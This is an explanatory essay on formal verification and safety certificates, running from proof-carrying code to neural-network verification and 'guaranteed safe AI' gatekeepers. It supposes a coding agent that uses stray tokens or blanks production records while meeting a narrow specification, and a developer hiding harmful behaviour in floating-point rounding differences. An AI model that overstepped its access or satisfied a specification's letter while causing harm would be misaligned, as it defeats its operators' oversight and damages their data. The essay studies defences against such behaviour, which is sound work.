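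Some changes pass the check. If the attacker makes instruction 4 add 2 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same, because the policy doesn't restrict which value the program writes. The old proof is still valid, and the program still meets the policy's definition of safety. Any altered program therefore either fails the check or obeys the policy. But in this example the program now writes the wrong number in the table, and the host has no way to detect the error.

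### Certifying algorithms

Ordinary programs can supply certificates too. In 2011, McConnell and colleagues surveyed certifying algorithms, which return each answer along with a certificate that the answer is correct.

A simple example is two-colouring a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The task is to colour every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose the points A, B, C and D form a ring, with lines AB, BC, CD and DA. A certifying program outputs "yes" and a colouring, with A and C red and B and D blue. The checker then checks that each of the four lines joins a red point to a blue one.

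If we add a line from A to C, the program outputs "no" and returns the cycle A–B–C–A. The checker confirms that all three lines are in the graph and that three is odd. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, so if A is red, B must be blue and C must be red, but C is joined to A. The same problem arises in any cycle with an odd number of lines.

To find these certificates, the program colours one point, gives its neighbours the other colour and works outwards. If it finds a line joining two points of the same colour, it traces their paths back to where they meet. Those paths and the line form an odd cycle.

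The checker is sound, because no graph has both a two-colouring and an odd cycle. It is also complete, because every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. A buggy program may still give a wrong answer, but the checker will reject any certificate it supplies for that answer.

### Why checking is easier than finding

With three colours instead of two, a graph of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, and no known method finds a valid one quickly on every large graph. A computer can check a proposed colouring by looking at no more than 4,950 lines.

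Finding a proof usually takes more work than checking one. Someone looking for a proof has many possible next lines at each stage, most of which don't lead to a proof. The finished proof contains only the lines that worked, so a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a packet filter, thousands of times as long as the checker took to validate it.

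No program can find a proof for every safe program, so a host that requires proofs will reject some safe code. A supplier who cannot find a proof can often change the code to make the proof easier. For example, if the supplier cannot prove that an address is within bounds, they can add an instruction that checks the address and stops the program if it is out of bounds. The check slows the program but makes the proof simple.

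Certificates can also be much longer for one answer than for its opposite. A valid three-colouring is a short certificate that a graph can be three-coloured, but no known type of certificate is short for every graph that cannot be. Safety claims often have this difficulty because they assert that no input leads to harm. A single harmful input refutes such a claim, but confirming it may take a very long proof.

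### What the verifier still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to guarantee the property it certifies. With proof-carrying code, it includes the checker, the policy and the model of the machine, but not the supplier or the theorem prover, because the checker would catch their mistakes.

Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, and they pointed out that programmers who distrusted it could easily write their own. A checker also has to examine everything the supplier sends. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a security firm's audit of Miden, a system that lets an untrusted computer run a program and prove that it ran correctly. The auditors found an unvalidated input from the untrusted side, which an attacker could have used to forge signatures and steal account holders' funds.

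An error in the policy can be just as damaging. For ordinary whole numbers, *x* + 1 is always greater than *x*, but on a 64-bit machine this fails for the largest 64-bit number. If the policy allowed proofs to use that rule, a supplier could prove false statements about which addresses are safe. The host must also meet the policy's assumptions. Necula and Lee's policy let filters assume that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network. If the kernel passed on a shorter packet, a filter with a valid proof might read past the end of it.

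The model of the machine describes what each instruction does. Necula and Lee left out timing and other details of the processor because a complete model would have been very complex and hard to trust. A proof in their model therefore can't rule out that a program leaks a secret through its running time.

People often prove properties of the source code programmers write, which a compiler then translates into machine code. The compiler becomes part of the trusted base, since a bug in it can turn safe source code into an unsafe program. One remedy is to prove that the compiler is correct. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Another remedy is to prove the property of the machine code directly, as Necula and Lee did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary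 Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the smaller trusted base as a reason for doing this with programs for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers.

The trusted base for a large system can still be substantial. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine model, which a verifier has to judge before relying on the result.

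### A valid proof of the wrong property

A specification is an exact statement of the property a system should have. If it leaves something out, a program can satisfy it and still be useless or harmful. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

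Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a policy included the assumptions that packets are at least 64 bytes long and that they are shorter than 60 bytes, a supplier could prove any filter safe, including one that erases the kernel's memory. A verifier can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions.

Even with a valid proof that the coding agent cannot delete production data, the agent could still overwrite every record with blanks. The checker can't detect such gaps, so a verifier has to read the specification and think about what could go wrong. Writing a specification is much harder when the property is "causes no harm", because nobody knows how to define harm exactly.

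In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the sorting example supports them. A faster theorem prover would prove sooner that code meets the bad specification, but it would not reveal what the specification is missing.

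### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs about real software took more work than most developers could spare. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would make such proofs much easier to produce, even if the models sometimes write nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

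Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, by October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Each fuzz test already defined what counted as a failure, such as a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted the tests automatically into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, too many for fuzzing to try them all.

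*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs contain about 180 million lines. Someone reading one line a second nonstop would need more than five years to finish. OpenNET reports around 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for a program's data) in the widely used library libexpat.

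EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call a library. They assume a model of the Linux operating system running on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. An application that calls the same library in another way may still crash it. A program can also produce the wrong output without crashing. Claude proved a stronger property for one piece of software, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel: that it conforms to the published standard for its data format.

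AI has reduced the cost of mathematical proofs as well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Claude wrote the computer-checked version in 11 days, working largely on its own, in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program called a kernel can check. (This kernel is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.)

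The next month, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had believed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis, the running time of any method grows exponentially with *n*. Both companies' models found methods whose running time grows more slowly, and both results have proofs in Lean.

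The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input, and it carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". That label would be a good reason to withhold belief in an ordinary mathematical paper, because readers depend on the author and referees having understood the argument. But people who trust neither the company nor its model can check a Lean proof by running the checker themselves, without understanding why the algorithm works. They rely instead on Lean's kernel and on the theorem being stated correctly.

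Someone does need to read the formal statement, as Popular AI pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) the day after OpenAI's announcement. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider had already read it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), he found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it gives customers no reason to expect faster software.

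AI-written proofs also need a more reliable checker. A model that tries millions of candidate proofs, and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one, may find a bug in the checker that no human author would have come across. A Lean file can also assume what it is supposed to prove, by declaring it an axiom. A careful verifier therefore has Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on and runs the proof through a second, independently written checker.

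With those precautions, even a rival state could accept such a certificate, because its value doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. The state would have to agree to the specification and the model of the machine, and see the code, which the developer may want to keep secret. A proof could support the subclaim that the coding agent's own token cannot delete production data, because conventional software enforces that limit. The subclaim that the agent never uses any other token depends on a neural network, and even writing a specification for one is difficult.

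## Certificates for neural networks

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Nobody knows how to express "never uses a stray token" as a condition on those numbers, but some narrower properties are easy to write down. A specification for a network consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set.

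Most research concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same class to every version of the image in which each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up to two brightness levels in either direction, so a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has about 10^2,147 altered versions.

In many networks, the only step other than multiplying and adding is the relu (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. This step causes most of the difficulty, because the network's formula depends on which relus receive negative numbers.

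### Bounds and case splits

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output is

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂)

and the developer claims that y is never more than 0.3.

The way to check this that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works out a range for each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. After the relu, each term lies between 0 and 0.2, so y is at most 0.4. This bound is sound, since y never exceeds 0.4, but it is too loose to prove the claim. It is loose because the method bounds each term separately, even though both use the same x₂. The first term reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is −0.1 and the second only when x₂ is 0.1, so they can't both reach 0.2 at once.

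A verification tool can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases according to the signs of the two inner terms. In each case, the ReLUs disappear and the output becomes a simple formula.

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 0.2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 0.2 |
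| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 0.2, and the developer's claim is correct.

Better bounds can make some splits unnecessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN, which encloses each relu between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is

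relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so relu(z) is at most z/2 + 0.1. Adding the bounds for the two terms cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 0.2, which is at most 0.3. CROWN therefore proves the claim without splitting. It cannot prove the tighter bound y ≤ 0.25, which also holds.

To prove the tighter claim, a tool can use branch and bound. It calculates a bound, splits on one relu if the bound is too loose, and repeats this in each half. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first term is zero and y is at most 0.2, so only the other half needs a second split. The tool finishes after three cases instead of four. Skipping cases matters much more in a network with 300 relus, which has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

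A tool that only calculates bounds is incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown" for a true claim. A tool that can also keep splitting the problem into smaller cases will eventually find a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory.

Loose bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some intermediate steps and compared the results with CROWN's. In a two-layer network the two methods agreed almost exactly, but in a six-layer network the bounds differed by more than 700. The looser bounds were still sound, but an upper limit 700 too high is of little use for showing which class the network will assign to an image.

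### From Reluplex to bound propagation

Early tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to networks with relus. It starts with values that may break some of the relu rules and repairs them step by step, splitting a relu into its two cases only when necessary.

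Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, their method for proving properties of neural networks, on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each one takes in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advises whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This proof covers a whole range of flight conditions, so it is much more useful in a safety case than a proof of robustness around a few examples.

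They also proved that verifying relu networks is NP-complete. Any 3-SAT problem can be written as a relu network whose output reaches 1 only if some combination of values meets all the problem's conditions, so a fast method for verifying every relu network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that going through a network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible way to verify it. For a network with *d* inputs and *n* neurons in a layer, the running time would have to grow as *n* to a power proportional to *d*. That argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI models refuted in October 2026. The lower bound may still be true, but it now needs another proof.

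The refutation doesn't make verification fast. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables, which is only a little better than exponential. Verification also remains NP-complete.

The leading tools now rely on bound propagation. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lower lines to tighten the bounds and includes the conditions from each case split in the same calculation. It can then bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Memory is often the limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and once the tool starts splitting cases, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

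### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

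The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of these problems, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, and without that set the share settled falls to 91 per cent. The table gives the tool's results on five sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
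|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 problems within the time limit, many in about two seconds.

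The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62 per cent of those for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain several kinds of non-linear step besides the ReLU, and each needs its own bounds.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot's safety problems. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property requires the classifier to give the right answer at every point in a box that contains several paraphrases of the sentence. The classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in 61 per cent of the boxes, though perhaps at points that match no real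 sentence. The successful proofs did not cover the language model or any paraphrase outside the box.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such image classifier in the competition classifies 84 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66 per cent its answer provably stays correct under every change of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are only 57 and 35 per cent. Even for networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems, though the organisers had weighted the set towards hard cases.

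The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote it in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

The competition can miss wrong answers because it penalises a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer set had already removed almost every image for which they could find one. On that set, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, 77 more than any other tool. It may have a better method, or some of its answers may be wrong. ACT received full marks, but a verifier could not safely rely on its answers without seeing a proof.

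### Proofs for a separate checker

A counterexample needs no separate certificate, because anyone can check it by running it through the network. To certify that no counterexample exists, a tool has to record its proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of this record, a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each end point has a list of multipliers.

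In one case of the worked example, both inner terms are positive or zero, so y = 2x₁. The input range gives x₁ ≤ 0.1, and the certificate for this case is the multiplier 2. The checker multiplies both sides of this inequality by 2, gets y ≤ 0.2, and confirms that y cannot exceed 0.3. It then checks the other cases the same way and confirms that all the cases together cover every input.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that a checker is useful only if it is much simpler than the tool whose proofs it checks. A checker is also more convincing if someone else wrote it. The verification tool Marabou first checked its proofs with a program inside Marabou, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then built a separate checker in Imandra, a system that also lets people prove that the checker is correct.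 In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) presented a tool that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that an existing independent checker can read them. The tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of their tests.

These proofs can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the tree, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Only a handful of tools produce proofs, and Isac and colleagues observe that most tools prioritise speed and scale over reliability. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs that a property holds, though its organisers hope to require them eventually. For now, a verifier who accepts a competition-style result usually has to include a large, complicated program in the trusted base.

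### Arithmetic on real hardware

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but processors round after each step. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1, which is the exact answer in either order.

Floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched near the limits of what a tool had proved and found inputs that the network misclassified even though the tool had certified it as robust there. They also designed networks that made another tool give wrong answers.

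Doing the proof with more precise arithmetic does not solve the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that such a proof describes a theoretical network, while customers run a different one whose results depend on the hardware and software. A dishonest developer could exploit the difference, for example by building the sum above into a network and making some harmful behaviour depend on the result being 0. A proof in exact arithmetic would rule out that behaviour, but it would occur on any processor that adds before subtracting.

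The competition also had trouble with rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on a fixed reference installation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule does not fully settle borderline cases, because the reference installation also rounds.

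Tools can allow for rounding when they calculate bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. Another approach is to verify the network as the program that customers will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 C test programs with known answers for tools that attempt this. With either approach, the safety case has to name the hardware and software that the proof covers, and a change of processor may require a new proof.

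### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse a large network by treating it as a black box. It adds random noise to each number in the input, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability that it gets the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance

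R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that is enough to change every value by about five brightness levels.

The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the example, a change of size 0.58 could at worst reduce the top class's share from 99 to 88 per cent. A change of 1.16 could reduce it to 50 per cent, and another class might then have an equal share.

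The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier has to estimate it from samples. If 300 noisy copies all get the same class, the 3/n bound gives 95 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, and p_B is then at most 0.01. About 690 copies would raise the confidence to 99.9 per cent. Enlarging the radius is much harder, since 3,000 copies without an exception would support a radius of about 1.55, and 30,000 would support only 1.86.

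Here the checker can satisfy the assumptions behind the 3/n bound, which ordinary tests of frontier models break. The checker generates the noise itself, so the samples are independent and come from a known distribution. The smoothed classifier also adds the same kind of noise in use, so it has no separate test conditions to detect. However, each answer requires many runs of the network, and heavy noise makes the answers less accurate. The method also suits images better than text, because adding a number to a word is meaningless.

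### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Robustness concerns one answer at a time. A controller for a drone or a boiler gives thousands of answers in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it must give the next. Engineers can prove that such a system stays safe indefinitely by finding a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every possible starting state.
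2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative at the next step.

Suppose a boiler and its controller together turn a temperature T into 0.9T + 7 one minute later. The boiler starts at 60 degrees or below and becomes dangerous at 100. Let B be T − 80. The first two conditions hold. The third holds because a temperature of at most 80 becomes at most 79 a minute later. The boiler can therefore never reach 100 degrees.

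A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. The function is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For example, if the difference between a boiler's temperature and 70 degrees shrinks by a tenth each minute, the size of that difference is a Lyapunov function, and it proves that the boiler settles at 70 degrees.

For complicated systems nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the function. They combine this network with the controller and a model of the system's physics, and use a verification tool to prove that the conditions hold for every state in a region. A bad certificate fails this check, just as a bad loop invariant does in proof-carrying code.

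VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, and half of the certificates were invalid. In another set, the task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The network had only 275 parameters, yet just two tools could prove any of the properties. Those two settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

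The drone's physics in these problems came from a small neural network that researchers had trained to approximate the real equations. A real drone may drift away from its target in a wind that the approximation leaves out, even though the proof is valid.

### The distance to frontier language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, but only to small ones and for very small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper examines whether the model's behaviour stays the same when those numbers change slightly.

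Some of their certificates concern attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use. Previous research had identified two heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify, on 60 prompts, that each head kept its focus under small changes. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other. Ordinary inspection had not revealed this difference, so certificates can already help researchers understand a model.

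These certificates are much weaker as evidence of safety. The changes they allow are mostly between 0.001 and 0.002 in each number, which Zhang and colleagues put at 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified region around a prompt therefore doesn't cover replacing even one word. Zhang and colleagues' results for the whole network also use an error estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, instead of a proven limit. They tested 450 cases for counterexamples and found none, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

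The computation required rises quickly with size. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified about 41 per cent of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91 per cent might be certifiable. Each case took about 45 minutes. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and a coding agent may read a great many files before it acts.

Faster tools would still need a specification. For the coding agent, "no command contains the characters of any token but the agent's own" would be inadequate, because the agent could satisfy it by writing a short script that reads another token from a file and sends it to the hosting provider. A better specification would have to describe what the customer's computer does with each command, which the network's weights do not determine. The developer would do better to route every request to the provider through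 a small conventional program, outside the agent's control, that blocks any token except the agent's own. Existing methods can prove that such a program works.

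## Proposals to certify the safety of whole AI systems

A proof about a program that blocks stray tokens rules out one way the coding agent could do damage. Regulators and governments would like certificates for much broader claims, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design for such certificates, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes work of this kind among its priorities.

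### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either by checking a proof or by calculating an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

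The world model is necessary because a proof about a neural network alone can only relate its inputs to its outputs, and whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. For the coding agent, the world model would describe how the customer's computers and the hosting provider respond to each command. The specification might require that no production record be changed or deleted. Before running a batch of commands, the agent would have to supply a proof that, under the world model, the commands meet this requirement.

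Researchers call a verifier that approves individual actions a gatekeeper. Using a gatekeeper doesn't require understanding the neural network, just as running proof-carrying code doesn't require trusting its supplier. Dalrymple and colleagues think modelling the world may be easier than explaining the network. They compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

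### Specifying harm

Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. Writing one that rules out harm in general is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harmful.

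Developers can use a measure that is easier to check than safety itself, such as the number of production records, but an unsafe system may still meet it, for example by blanking out every record.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about misinformation, noting that a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. A commenter on the essay who shared his doubts raised the problem of harm to other people's systems. To prove that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, a verifier would have to account for software they have never seen.

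One response is to specify something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, so the specification needs a list of pathogens but no definition of harm. Another is to forbid more than necessary, for example by giving the coding agent no network access, which simplifies the specification but makes the agent less useful. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), suggests limiting how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harm that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to define the harmful outcomes.

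Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. But an error in the specification matters more when the evidence is a proof, because a proof checker cannot detect harm that nobody thought to forbid. A person testing the coding agent may notice such harm.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check covered only faults in the code. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributed about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

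Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with 2 billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

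*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes both a synthesiser that refuses to make certain pathogens and a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. One reader commented on Dickson's essay that it attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes, since a synthesiser could refuse to make known pathogens. But the proposal includes the stronger claim too, and Dickson's objection is strong against the system that assesses any sequence. The objection has little force against a list of known pathogens, though such a list offers no protection against a new virus.

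A world model can include its own uncertainty. For people, whom nobody can predict precisely, it can specify a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to discount a proof when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps gives at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

confidence that the system will meet the specification in reality. With an error chance of 1 in 10,000, this is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps, but only 0.005 per cent for 100,000 steps. Suppose a system takes 100,000 steps a year and the verifier wants the yearly risk to be below one in ten million. The chance of a modelling error at each step would have to be below about one in a trillion, which no feasible amount of testing could establish. Shorter deployments help, as does a monitor that switches to a simple backup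 system when events contradict the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably plan and carry out a catastrophe, a model of the world accurate enough for verification must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the system only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while the verifier needs one that covers every plan the system might try. The system's model may also be inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can read.

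Every safety case relies on assumptions about the world. A formal world model makes those assumptions explicit, so a verifier can challenge them. This is an advantage even if the resulting "guarantee" is only as good as the assumptions.

### The cost of proving every action safe

Even with a good model and specification, someone has to find the proofs. AI has made this much easier for conventional software, as Anthropic's results for 123 libraries show. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected little help with models and specifications before superintelligence. The evidence on specifications still supports him. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of formal verification for AI agents' plans, found that AI systems translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong.

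A gatekeeper that requires proofs of safety will also reject some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any checkable set of rules that approves every safe program also approves some unsafe ones. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for a counterexample, and deletes the database if it finds one, is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Certifying this program would therefore prove the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

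This limit matters less than it may seem. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that developers can design systems to be verifiable and do not have to verify arbitrary software. Pérez-Acle concludes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs written to cause it, not from typical ones.

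The practical drawbacks may be a bigger obstacle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which agents carrying out transactions did not reliably complete tasks safely, even when most unsafe actions were blocked. The survey found that only runtime monitoring, which checks one or a few steps at a time, had reached commercial use. Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers who used AI only to build verified software, in place of general-purpose AI, could not compete.

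### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

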